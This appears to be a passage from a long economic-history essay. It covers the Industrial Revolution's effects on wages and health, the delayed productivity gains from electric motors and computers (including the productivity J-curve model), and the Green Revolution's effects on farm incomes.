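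The number of hand-loom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. Retirement alone cannot explain the 83% fall by 1850. If weavers' ages had been evenly spread over a 45-year working life and nobody new had joined, about 42% would have retired in those nineteen years. Some weavers died, and many others must have left in mid-career. Nobody knows what they earned afterwards, but the earnings of those who stayed never recovered. In the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver.

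English bootmaking declined differently. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of the trade, based on census records from 1851 to 1911. Mechanisation eliminated 152,000 craft jobs and created 144,000 new ones, but rarely displaced existing bootmakers. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. By contrast, young people were still learning to weave long after weaving had stopped paying well.

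### Health, children and hours

Even a perfect wage series would leave out much of what workers cared about. The historian E. P. Thompson made this point in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), and the journalist Sarah O'Connor revived it in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* during the 2026 argument over Engels' pause. She quotes his remark that some of the period's bitterest conflicts were over matters "not encompassed by cost-of-living series". These included health, working hours, child labour, security and independence.

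Independence is the hardest of these to measure. A family weaving at home could choose when to eat and talk or sing while working, and Thompson argued that weavers resisted the factories until poverty left them no choice. Those who turned down better-paid factory work evidently valued this freedom. The pay gap doesn't measure how much, because many other weavers would have taken a factory job if they could have found one.

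Historians use adult height as a guide to childhood health, because poor food, repeated illness and heavy work can all stunt growth. *Nutritional status and physical growth in Britain, 1750–1980* (Floud, 2011) finds that British men became taller from the mid-18th century until the generation born in the late 1820s, and then shorter. *Optimists or pessimists?* (Cinnirella, 2008) finds that height declined over 1740–1865, except for a partial recovery among men born between 1805 and 1814. The two studies disagree about the early decades, but both find that men born from about 1830 were getting shorter, just as average wages were starting to rise.

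Even this decline may not be real. Most British height records come from prisons and a volunteer army. Suppose half of all young men are 165 cm tall and half are 171 cm, and both groups enlist equally. The average recruit is 168 cm. If new civilian jobs then draw away half of the taller recruits, the average recruit is 167 cm, even though the average height of all young men hasn't changed.

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, argue that this happened in Britain and America. Countries that conscripted soldiers measured nearly all young men, and their records rarely show a long decline in height. In 21 sets of North American records, most of them from selective groups such as soldiers and prisoners, the average fall in height between 1830 and 1890 was only about 0.2 cm. Later papers have questioned their argument, as Eric Schneider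 (2018) explains in *Sample Selection Biases And The Historical Growth Pattern Of Children*.

One English source avoids the problem, because constables in Dorset listed all men aged 18 to 45 for possible militia service in 1798 and 1799 and recorded their heights. *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020) used 6,753 of these measurements and found that married men were about as tall as older army recruits. Army records were therefore a fair guide to men's heights at that date. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Bodenhorn and colleagues claim that the bias changed as the economy grew, and the Dorset lists cover only two years in a county without large towns.

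The evidence on conditions in the cities is clearer. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 33 privies served 7,095 people, or 215 people each. Edwin Chadwick's sanitary report of 1842 gave the average age at death among labourers' families as 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The comparison exaggerates the difference in mortality, because a fast-growing town has more young children and therefore more child deaths. But cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis still made the cities far more dangerous.

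Where people lived could affect their children's survival more than what they earned. Jaadla and colleagues report that even in the late 19th century, differences in infant mortality between classes came mainly from the places each class lived in. A labourer who moved to Manchester for higher pay might therefore raise the national average wage while shortening his children's lives. National life expectancy stayed at about 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s. Its lasting rise began in the 1870s, about forty years after average wages had started to grow. Towns were then investing heavily in sewers and clean water.

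Children had always helped with spinning and weaving at home before the factories came. The mills made their work more regular and put it under an employer's control, with shifts of 12 hours or more. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week. An act of 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills. In the 1851 census, 37% of boys and 20% of girls aged 10 to 14 had an occupation. By 1881, a year after school became compulsory, the figures were 23% and 15%. Working hours and child labour in the mills began to fall at about the same time as wages began to rise, but Parliament had to legislate to bring this about.

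### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, at first expected machinery to benefit workers. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo disagreed, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not have this effect. But in 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* saying that his opinion had changed considerably.

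In the chapter's worked example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 and has £13,000 left to pay them the following year. One year, he has half of the workers build a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. After consuming his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. His profit is unchanged, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

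Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws. That August, soldiers attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 at a reform meeting in Manchester, and weavers' anger over their pay was part of the background. His earlier optimism made sense because he had seen weaving boom as spinning machines spread.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, and they acknowledge that nobody has identified a decisive moment. In Ricardo's example, a capitalist moves workers from producing necessities to building a machine. The example doesn't depend on events in Lancashire, where the power loom had replaced few weavers by 1821.

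His new position was also less gloomy than it sounds. He still opposed discouraging machinery, partly because he thought doing so would send capital abroad. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues read the chapter as predicting that higher productivity would increase saving and eventually the demand for labour. On that reading, Ricardo forecast that things would get worse before they got better, but did not say when. That was a reasonable forecast in 1821, when the national average had barely risen for a generation and nobody had yet seen industrial growth raise it.

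### Malthus, Engels and Marx

Thomas Malthus, a clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that higher wages would lead people to have more children, and that the extra workers would push wages back down. He had good evidence for this. Crafts and Mills estimate that before 1760 even slow population growth was enough to stop English real wages from rising. Faster technical progress then loosened that limit, but Malthus could hardly have detected the change from only a few decades of rising food prices and rapid population growth. In later editions of his essay, he accepted that people could keep wages up by delaying marriage.

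His followers had less excuse for blaming rural poverty on large families. Allen argues that the main cause was the loss of spinning work, which left farm labourers to support a household on one wage. They could have learned this by asking the women, as the writer William Cobbett did in the 1820s, when he found Cotswold villages where the spinning work had gone.

Friedrich Engels was 22 when he arrived in Manchester in late 1842, as Machajewski (2026) recounts in *The Digital Engels' Pause*. He worked at his father's cotton firm and spent his evenings walking through the mill workers' districts. That year the economy was severely depressed. In his 1845 book, he predicted a revolution in England that never came. Average wages were already rising by then, but no national wage series existed to show it, and a few years of recovery would have looked like an ordinary upswing. He was right about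 the bad housing and disease he saw, which persisted for decades after wages improved.

Engels eventually revised his view. In the preface to an 1892 English edition, he wrote that much of what he had described belonged to the past and that he had predicted an imminent revolution out of youthful enthusiasm. He thought that factory workers and members of the large trade unions had made lasting gains, while most other workers had gained much less.

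*The Communist Manifesto*, which Karl Marx wrote with Engels in 1848, claimed that the modern worker was sinking deeper into poverty as industry advanced. By 1867, when Marx published the first volume of *Capital*, the average wage had been rising for about thirty years. He was now arguing that workers' position would worsen whether their pay was high or low, a claim that wage figures could not disprove. Yet the same book describes how shorter hours had improved factory workers' health, so he knew that reform could work within capitalism.

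### Did new tasks and political power bring the gains?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages rose once two conditions were met. First, technology had to create new tasks instead of only replacing workers. Railways and heavy industry needed people for jobs that had not existed before, and factories later hired designers, repairers and clerks. Second, workers had to gain enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. Before 1832, fewer than 10% of British men could vote. Trade unions were illegal until 1824, while mill owners could agree not to hire anyone who had left a neighbouring mill.

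The dates fit the first condition better than the second. In Crafts's series, average wages were already growing strongly in the 1830s and 1840s. The railways began to spread in the 1830s, although Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that new tasks did not become widespread until after 1850. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to only about one man in five, mostly from the middle class. Most men could not vote until 1884, and unions did not gain secure legal status until the 1870s. Political power therefore cannot have started the rise in average wages, though it may have helped sustain it.

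Crafts estimates that labour's share of income barely changed between 1820 and 1860, apart from a temporary rise around 1850. This is a further difficulty for the view that employers used their power to keep the gains from machinery, because the share should then have fallen while workers were weakest and recovered as they grew stronger.

Acemoglu and Johnson's best evidence comes from the cotton mills. Factory workers' real wages hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850, although productivity grew rapidly and some owners made fortunes. Mill workers' weak bargaining position could explain this. But tens of thousands of displaced weavers were also looking for work in the same towns, and their competition could have held wages down even if unions had been free to organise.

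Power probably mattered more for hours, child labour and sanitation, because these improved through legislation. Even there, workers did not need the vote to win reform. A Parliament elected by a small minority passed the Factory Acts of 1833 and 1847 after campaigns in which workers without votes played a large part.

The weavers campaigned too, repeatedly petitioning Parliament, which held inquiries but did not protect their pay. More political power might have won them compensation or help finding other work, and so reduced what they lost while others gained, though it could not have made hand weaving competitive with the power looms of the 1830s.

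## Electric motors and computers: why productivity gains came late

While power looms ruined the hand weavers because the looms worked, electric motors and computers disappointed people because firms spent heavily on both for years before productivity growth picked up. Many forecasts of a productivity J-curve for AI now rely on the theory that economists built to explain these delays.

### One engine, many belts

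Shops sold electric light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David.

David starts with the steam-powered factory, where one large engine turned a long shaft and belts carried the motion to every machine at the same speed. Owners built several floors around the engine and placed machines within reach of the shaft, even if workers had to carry half-finished goods back and forth.

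The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes increased output from the same labour and capital, which Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers more important than the energy saved. Steam still supplied about 80% of the power for American factory machinery around 1900, but by 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%.

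Factory owners had good reason to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose a steam factory costs $10 per unit of output to run, while an electric one costs $7 to run and another $4 to build. An owner who already has a steam factory keeps it, because switching would bring the total to $11. A newcomer has to build a factory either way. If a steam factory costs $3 per unit to build, its total is $13, so the newcomer chooses electricity. The new layout therefore spread only as firms built new factories, which engineers and managers had to learn how to design. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply after the First World War, about forty years after the first generating stations opened.

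Electrification is better evidence of a delay in productivity gains than of an initial dip. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4% a year both from 1890 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1966. Averages over such long periods could hide a bad decade, but they give no sign that electric motors lowered productivity before raising it.

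### Trial and error in French cotton mills

Most factories that adopt a new technology keep some of the old one, which makes it hard to tell what the new one contributed. French cotton spinning is an exception. Households did the spinning until about 1800, and firms took it up only when they had machines, so every mill in the early records used the new technology.

Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, collected records of individual mills from French archives and found that productivity was low at first and varied widely, because owners had to discover by trial and error how to lay out a mill and organise the work. Productivity then grew rapidly for several decades, mainly because the least productive mills disappeared, while newcomers adopted methods that had worked elsewhere. Industries that could use new machinery without reorganising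 did not show this pattern, which is good evidence that reorganisation was the cause.

An industry's productivity can rise in this way even if no existing mill improves. Suppose five mills produce 40 units per worker and five of the same size produce 100, for an average of 70. If the five less productive mills close and five new ones match the more productive mills, the average rises by 43%, but the owners who guessed wrong get none of that gain.

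The early mills were less productive than later ones, but probably more productive than hand spinners. Spinning mules saved so much labour that even a badly run mill should have had a large advantage. Reorganisation slowed the gains, but output per worker did not have to fall below its old level before rising.

### Solow's remark and the surge of 1995 to 2004

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to David, American TFP growth had fallen from about 1.4% a year to 0.04% between 1966 and 1989. Labour productivity also grew slowly after Solow's review. In private business outside farming, it rose by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, 2.25 percentage points less than in 1950–1972.

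Economists offered competing explanations. Some blamed the statistics, and others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel argued that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. From 1987 to 1993, the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year and the stock of software by 15%, but they earned only about 0.9% and 0.7% of national income. Their contribution to annual growth was therefore

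0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.26 percentage points

David accepted that this might explain why computers had added little, but it did not explain why TFP growth had collapsed. He thought the economy was going through a long transition, as it had with electric motors. Firms had to retrain workers and reorganise, some of their investment would be wasted, and old skills and equipment would lose value.

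This account explains the slow payoff from computers better than it explains the collapse in productivity growth. The slowdown began well before the personal computer went on sale in 1981. And if computers were still too small a part of the economy to add much to growth in the late 1980s, they probably didn't reduce it much in the 1970s.

The payoff did come, with official TFP growth averaging 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004. David had been making his "cautious optimist" argument since 1989, so he deserves credit for predicting a recovery while the figures were still getting worse. But he gave no date beyond saying that such changes usually take decades, and he said success was not guaranteed. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt complained in 1997 that the "long run" was too vague to be much use in managing an economy. The recovery was also short, with TFP growth averaging only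 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017.

### The productivity J-curve model

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned part of David's argument into a model of measurement error. Statisticians count a firm's computers as investment but treat most of the intangible investment that goes with them as a running cost. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs's economists made the same point about AI spending, according to Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say*.

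Standard growth accounting starts from recorded output Y, which depends on capital K, labour L and total factor productivity A:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Let g(Y) be the growth rate of Y, and likewise for the other quantities. In competitive markets, each input adds to growth in proportion to its share of income. With r as the annual cost of a unit of capital and w as the wage, TFP growth is therefore

g(A) = g(Y) − (rK/Y) × g(K) − (wL/Y) × g(L)

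Now let N be the value of the unrecorded intangibles that firms build in a year, and U the stock of intangibles they already have. True output is Y + N, and U helps to produce it:

Y + N = A* × F*(K, U, L)

A* is true productivity. Let η be the unrecorded share of true output, N/(Y + N), and let u be the share of true output that the stock U earns. True output then grows at a rate of (1 − η) × g(Y) + η × g(N). Payments to capital and labour are a smaller fraction of true output than of recorded output, so their shares also shrink by a factor of 1 − η. Subtracting the contributions of all three inputs leaves

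g(A*) = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × g(N) − u × g(U)

The error in the official figure is therefore

g(A) − g(A*) = u × g(U) − η × [g(N) − g(A)]

The second term on the right comes from missing output. When a technology is new, firms rapidly increase the rate at which they build intangibles, so g(N) is high. But they do not yet own many, so u is close to zero. The second term therefore outweighs the first, and official TFP growth is too low.

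The first term arises because official statistics leave out an input. Years later, firms own a large stock of intangibles that helps them produce goods. Statisticians count the extra goods but not the stock, so they attribute the extra output to productivity. By then investment in new intangibles has slowed, so the first term is larger and official TFP growth is too high. Once both investment and the stock grow steadily, the error in the growth rate largely disappears.

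### A worked case

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, no recorded capital and constant true productivity. Each year, a worker can make one unit of goods or build one unit of intangibles. Each unit of intangibles adds 0.2 units of goods a year, starting the year after it is built, and a tenth of the stock wears out annually. Investing in intangibles therefore returns 10% a year after wear.

| Year | Workers building intangibles | Stock at start of year | Recorded output (goods) | Goods plus new intangibles | Official TFP growth |
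|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 100.4 | −1.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 5.8 | 95.2 | 101.2 | −1.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 11.2 | 94.2 | 102.2 | −1.0% |
| 5 | 8 | 18.1 | 95.6 | 103.6 | +1.5% |
| 10 | 8 | 43.4 | 100.7 | 108.7 | +0.8% |
| 20 | 8 | 67.3 | 105.5 | 113.5 | +0.3% |
| Long run | 8 | 80.0 | 108.0 | 116.0 | 0% |

Recorded output falls for four years, passes its old level in year 10 and ends up 8% higher. Total output never falls, and the later gains come from assets that people have paid for. But a statistician who knows only the number of workers and the quantity of goods would conclude that productivity had fallen and then risen sharply.

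The dip is only partly a statistical artifact. In year 4, people have about 6% fewer goods to consume, but the accounts are misleading because they omit the eight units of new assets that people built instead.

The curve also doesn't show what happens to wages. In this example, a worker can always produce one unit of something, so in a competitive market pay stays at one unit throughout, and all the extra income goes to whoever owns the intangibles. With different assumptions, workers could gain or lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless cite Engels' pause as an example of the long investment period they describe. Unrecorded investment might help explain why measured British productivity grew slowly, but not why workers' purchasing power grew even more slowly.

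### Inferring intangibles from share prices

To apply the model, an economist needs to know how much firms spend on assets that nobody records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer this from the stock market. If investors value firms correctly, a firm's market value V is the sum of its recorded assets, each multiplied by the value of a unit together with the intangibles that accompany it:

V = λ₁K₁ + λ₂K₂ + …

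They estimated these multipliers from the accounts and market values of listed American companies from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value. They count anything above a dollar as hidden intangibles. A dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) was associated with about $2.70 of market value, or about $2.20 when they compared the same firm at different times. The $2.20 figure fell to about $1.50 after they also allowed for accumulated spending on sales and administration.

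They had no comparable company data for computers, so they relied on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. In that study, each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. Their main estimates use $10, which implies $9 of hidden intangibles for every recorded dollar.

The stock of hidden intangibles, U, is also unknown. They assume that it grows as fast as recorded capital. National accountants usually calculate capital's share of income as whatever labour doesn't receive, and with that convention the correction becomes

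g(A*) = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × [g(N) − g(K)]

Suppose official TFP growth is 1%, hidden investment is 5% of true output and capital grows by 3% a year. If hidden investment grows by 15% a year, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (15 − 3) = 1.55%. If it grows by only 4%, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (4 − 3) = 1%, and the official figure is right. Even a large amount of hidden investment causes little error unless it is growing unusually fast.

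Companies have invested steadily in R&D for decades, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel, and correcting for them lowers the level of TFP in 2017 by just 1.6%. Correcting for hardware raises TFP by 3.2% at the end of 2016, or by 3.7% in later estimates by Syverson (2022). Correcting for software raises it by more than 12%, because investment in software was still growing quickly. With all three corrections, American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

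The 15.9% error in the level of productivity built up over about half a century, and its size depends heavily on the multiplier of 10. The adjusted level was still growing faster than the official one in 2017, so software had not reached the second half of the J. Hardware had entered that half after the dot-com bust, when investment slowed and official figures slightly overstated growth in parts of the following years.

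### Goldman's estimates for computers

In July 2026, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs measured more directly how long computers took to raise productivity, by comparing industries' investment in information and communications technology with their later productivity. According to *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), she found a modest drag for the first four years and little effect for the next four. The gains became statistically significant only after year eight and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12.

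Peng attributes the delay partly to chips and telecoms equipment, which stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s, and to the internet, which was of little use until enough people had joined it. But the biggest obstacle was reorganisation. She estimates that each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of investment in software, data systems and new ways of working, and firms did not spend heavily on reorganising until the mid-1990s. The largest gains went to the industries that invested most in redesigning their work, not to those that bought computers first or spent the most on hardware. This resembles the French evidence, though firms that expect large gains may also be more willing to reorganise.

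Lichtenberg counts from 1981, when the personal computer went on sale. On Peng's timetable, significant gains should then have appeared by 1989 and peaked around 1993, but David's figures show very weak productivity growth throughout those years, and Lichtenberg himself dates the national boom to about 15 years after 1981. The timetable makes more sense if it starts when an industry begins to invest heavily, which many did well after 1981. Anyone who applies Peng's eight and twelve years to another technology has to choose a starting date, and the launch date is probably too early.

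Her $1.70 is also far below the $9 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume. The two figures are not directly comparable, because hers is a minimum, covers spending rather than market value, and includes software. But using her figure would lower the multiplier from 10 to about 2.7 and make the correction to official TFP much smaller.

### Objections to the J-curve

In a 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that hidden investment might explain part of the recent slowdown in productivity growth. Their later estimates do not support this for the intangibles that accompany R&D, hardware and software.

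| TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for intangibles | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

The adjustment makes the slowdown larger, because official figures understated growth more before 2004 than after. The draft also cites work by Syverson showing that other kinds of mismeasurement, such as uncounted benefits from free digital services, are probably too small to explain the slowdown.

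The estimates hold the multiplier constant, so they understate recent growth if each dollar of computing came with more hidden investment after 2004 than before. But to eliminate the slowdown, the correction for 2005–2017 would have to be 1.80 percentage points a year instead of 0.31, nearly six times as large. Intangibles can still affect the level of productivity, but they do not explain why its growth slowed.

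In the same estimates, the gap between official and adjusted TFP opened mainly in the 1990s, too late to explain Solow's remark. Hidden investment linked to software made official growth too low by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year in the late 1990s. On these figures, the surge of 1995–2004 was even stronger than it looked, which undermines the common account that the 1980s were the bottom of the J-curve and the surge was the measured gain that followed. Computers may well have raised productivity late because firms had to reorganise, as David and Peng argue, but that is a delay in actual productivity, which better accounting would not remove.

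Another weakness of the method is that it relies on share prices. Investors may value a company highly because they expect it to profit from weak competition, even if it never gave up any output to build an asset. Suppose a firm has $10 million of computers, and investors value the computers and everything attached to them at $100 million. The method counts the extra $90 million as intangibles. If half of that premium comes from monopoly power, the firm has only $45 million of intangibles and the multiplier falls from 10 to 5.5.

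Investors also make mistakes. Goldman Sachs' *What the booms in electricity and internet show about AI* describes a large boom and bust in asset prices as Americans adopted the internet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' multiplier for R&D varies considerably from year to year, although the usefulness of a laboratory probably doesn't change that fast.

They have partial answers. Their data cover more than five decades, so one bubble should not dominate the average, and a bubble that inflated all shares equally would not explain why R&D earns a premium while ordinary assets do not. They also repeated the calculations for computers with multipliers of 5, 3 and 2, and the correction for software remained noticeable. But these answers do not address monopoly, which could last for decades and be concentrated in the firms that use the most software, so the direction of their correction is more believable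 than its size.

The hardest objection to answer is that a theory with a flexible lag can fit almost any productivity record. Slow growth can be explained by firms still investing, and fast growth by the investment having paid off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do offer one way to be wrong, because they say a technology that fails to generate substantial intangible investment is not a general-purpose technology. But a defender can then keep the theory by saying that a failed technology was never general-purpose.

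If the need to reorganise work delays the gains from a new technology, the delay should differ between industries that need to reorganise and those that do not. French industries that could install machines without reorganising did follow a different path from cotton spinning. American industries that spent most on redesigning their work should also have gained most from computers, and Peng found that they did. These comparisons support the claim that reorganisation slows the gains, but they do not establish a standard length for the delay. Productivity in American manufacturing surged about forty years after the first generating stations, while the surge of the 1990s came about fifteen years after the personal computer.

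## The Green Revolution: harvests, incomes, health and water

In the mid-1960s, farmers in Asia and Latin America began replacing traditional wheat and rice with varieties that yielded far more grain. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* recounts that William Gaud, head of the American aid agency USAID, named this the Green Revolution to distinguish it from the Soviet Union's red one. Harvests rose within a few years, without the long delays that followed the electric motor and the computer. But some farmers lost income as grain became cheaper, and water supplies deteriorated while harvests grew.

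### Forecasts of famine and impoverishment

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, predicted mass starvation in poor countries by the mid-1970s. They urged the United States to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes.

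They had some reason to worry. Populations were growing faster than ever before, and drought in the mid-1960s had forced India to import American grain, as *Generating toxic landscapes* describes. But *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that India released two of the new wheat varieties in 1965, and that by 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh had planted nearly 10 million hectares. Famines in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, killed far fewer people than Ehrlich had predicted. Over about fifty years, the developing world's cereal output tripled while its population a little more than doubled, according to *Green Revolution* (Pingali, 2012).

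Other critics accepted that harvests would rise but expected the poor to suffer. Francine Frankel, a political scientist who studied five Indian districts in 1969, argued in *India's Green Revolution* (1971) that large farmers were taking most of the gains and that the widening gap threatened political stability. The economist Keith Griffin made a broader case in *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (1974). According to Hazell and Ramasamy's summary in *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (1991), he and like-minded critics expected large farmers to adopt the seeds first and drive crop prices down. These farmers would then evict tenants, buy out their smaller neighbours and replace labourers with machines, increasing inequality and perhaps absolute poverty.

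None of these was a worse-before-better forecast, because none gave a reason to expect recovery without major political change. Some economists already suspected that tractors, more than seeds, would concentrate rural income. Cline (1973), in *Interrelationships Between Agricultural Strategy and Rural Income Distribution*, considered mechanisation the policy most likely to do so.

### Why shorter plants yielded more

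Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and if a farmer gives them a lot of fertiliser, the grain grows heavy and the plants fall over. Breeders in Mexico and at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines developed plants with short, stiff stalks, which could hold up more grain and used less of their energy growing straw. Some of the new varieties also ripened sooner, so farmers with irrigation could grow more crops each year.

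The new plants needed water and chemicals to do well. Hazell and Ramasamy report that chemical fertiliser use rose almost sixfold between 1965 and 1985 in North Arcot, a rice-growing district of Tamil Nadu in southern India. The number of irrigation wells there rose by 68% over roughly the same period.

Public research centres bred the seed varieties and gave them away. Farmers could try the seed on one field without rebuilding anything comparable to a steam-powered factory, and they could keep part of the harvest for sowing and pass some on to a neighbour.

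Adapting plants to each region was the slow part. Evenson and Gollin (2001) estimate in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* that the first modern rice varieties would have suited only about 35% of India's rice land. Breeders had to add resistance to local pests and diseases before that share could exceed 80%. In sub-Saharan Africa, breeders first tried to save time by introducing Asian and Latin American varieties, but these did badly. Suitable varieties became available only in the 1980s.

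### Cheaper grain

Between 1960 and 2000, according to Pingali, yields per hectare in developing countries rose by 208% for wheat, 157% for maize and 109% for rice, but by only 36% for cassava, an African staple. Fertiliser and irrigation contributed to these increases, as did better seed.

Evenson and Gollin estimated the seeds' effect on prices by simulating world agricultural trade without the productivity gains from plant breeding in developing countries. In the simulation, food prices in 1999 were 35 to 66% higher than actual prices, and the share of young children in developing countries who were malnourished was six to eight percentage points higher. Simulated prices did not rise further because farmers in rich countries grew and exported more.

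The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how farmers and buyers respond to prices. The CGIAR, the donors' group that funds the breeding centres, commissioned the study and had an interest in a favourable answer. Even so, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003), Evenson and Gollin concluded that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did, though consumers generally gained from cheaper food. Mantell, reporting on the study, wrote that some farmers whose yields did not improve lost income.

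An invented example shows why. At first, every farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain per hectare at a cost of $700 and sells them for $10 each. The new seed raises the harvest to 150 sacks and the cost to $840, but it works only on irrigated land. Large farmers adopt it first, and small farmers follow a few years later.

| | Before | Large farms adopt | Small irrigated farms adopt too |
|---|---|---|---|
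| Price per sack | $10.00 | $9.00 | $8.80 |
| Income per hectare, large irrigated farm | $300 | $510 | $480 |
| Income per hectare, small irrigated farm | $300 | $200 | $480 |
| Income per hectare, farm without irrigation | $300 | $200 | $180 |

The small irrigated farm follows a J-curve. The farm without irrigation suffers a lasting loss, even though its owner has changed nothing. A farmer who eats most of the harvest would lose less than the table shows. A landless family that buys its grain benefits from the start, as long as its wages don't fall. A researcher who visited during the middle period would see Griffin's predictions coming true.

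### Small farmers and labourers

In 1973–74, a team from Cambridge and Madras universities surveyed 11 villages in North Arcot and found the new rice on only 13% of the rice land, although official statistics put the figure at 39%. When Hazell and Ramasamy's team surveyed the same villages in 1982–83, the new rice covered more than 90%. Hazell and Ramasamy concluded that small farmers had adopted it later than large farmers, but that small farmers and landless labourers eventually gained proportionally as much as large farmers.

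This finding is less secure because the district was still affected by drought during the second survey, so the researchers returned for a third in 1983–84, when the rains were good.

| North Arcot district | 1973–74 | 1982–83 | 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall (mm) | 732 | 751 | 1,272 |
| Rice area (thousand hectares) | 269 | 118 | 265 |
| Rice yield (kg per hectare) | 1,858 | 2,452 | 2,615 |
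| Rice output (thousand tonnes) | 500 | 290 | 693 |

Rice output was 42% lower in 1982–83 than in 1973–74, but a year later it was 39% higher than in 1973–74. Yields per hectare were above their 1973–74 level in both years. Output fell in 1982–83 because farmers were short of water and planted less land.

For the third survey, the team could afford to visit only five villages, and it chose those that the drought had hit hardest. These villages probably gained less than average from the new rice, but comparing a dry year with a wet one exaggerates whatever they gained. The surveys also sampled different households in each decade, so a small farmer who had sold up and left by 1983, as the critics had predicted, would not appear in the later figures.

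Inflation-adjusted profits per hectare of rice showed little trend in the district, because rice prices barely kept up with inflation and fertiliser costs rose. So farmers who became better off must have done so mainly in other ways, such as growing more crops each year. The new rice needed 5 to 10% more labour per hectare than the improved local varieties, despite some mechanisation. In a chapter of *The Green Revolution Reconsidered*, John Harriss recalls an earlier finding that the better-irrigated villages had more demand for labour and higher wages, contrary to what some people had expected.

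Hazell and Ramasamy also cite studies of other regions. In the Muda River region of Malaysia, the real income per head of landless rice workers rose by 97% between 1967 and 1974 after farmers adopted irrigation and new varieties, even though tractors took over land preparation. Landowners gained more than these workers did. In the Indian Punjab, families with smaller holdings gained relatively more than those with larger ones, and farmers hired more labour, but real wages did not rise. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, argued that rapid growth in rural incomes also depended on demand for labour outside farming.

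Most of the wider literature was less favourable. *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (Freebairn, 1995) reviewed more than 300 studies published between 1970 and 1989. About four-fifths of those that reached a conclusion found that inequality had increased. Western authors were more likely to find an increase than Asian authors. Essays and studies covering several countries were also more likely to find one, while case studies, particularly in India and the Philippines, more often found none.

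The count does not settle the question, since many essays may rest on the same few early surveys. But that doesn't automatically make the case studies better evidence. A survey of an irrigated district can't detect the income that farmers hundreds of miles away lose when grain prices fall, but a comparison between regions can. Small farmers may have caught up with large ones in the same village while dry regions fell behind irrigated ones.

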